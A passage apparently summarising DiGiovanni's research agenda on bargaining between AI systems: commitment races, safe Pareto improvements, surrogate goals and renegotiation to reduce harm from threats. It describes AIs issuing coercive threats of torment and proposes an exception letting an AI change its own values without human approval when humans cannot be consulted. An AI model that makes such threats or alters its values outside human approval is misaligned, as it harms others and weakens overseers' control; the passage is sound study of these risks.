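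Unlike most bargaining rules, methods of this kind don't require the parties to agree on what is fair. This is an advantage because parties may commit themselves before they discover that they disagree. DiGiovanni describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Making each commitment conditional on the other's might not help, since an AI that backs down when it meets a conflicting demand gives others a reason to make one.

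### Why safe improvements might still fail

Everyone's being better off under an agreement doesn't guarantee that each party will want to join it. DiGiovanni identifies three risks:

- A party that joins may demand more, because a breakdown has become less costly to it.
- A party that refuses to join may bargain harder against those who have joined.
- Different parties may insist on different improvements, which recreates the original dispute.

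DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that parties can avoid these risks if they make their commitments independently, don't expect to be punished for offering a milder outcome, and can each verify how the other would have behaved if it had faced different commitments. The agenda describes the last two conditions as open to question and proposes studying whether the result still holds when one party commits first.

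Surrogate goals show the first risk most clearly. Suppose A's AI would demand 50 per cent if carrying out a threat meant real torment, but demands 60 per cent because it knows that threats will only produce spheres. B then faces a tougher opponent and has less reason to cooperate. If B refuses and threatens real torment, the higher demand could make a disaster more likely. A may therefore have to adopt the surrogate goal before it makes its other bargaining decisions.

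Developers could also rule out such methods by accident. They might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against the AI acquiring dangerous ones. But if a conflict had killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult humans.

Surrogate goals and renegotiation are designed for parties who would do harm in order to get something else. A blackmailer who threatens torment to gain a galaxy can do just as well by threatening to make spheres. A fanatic who thinks heretics deserve torment has no use for spheres, and losing a simulated war would not satisfy a wish for real punishment. Even a blackmailer who accepts the spheres still gets concessions, so these methods can reduce the suffering threats cause without removing the reward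 for making threats.
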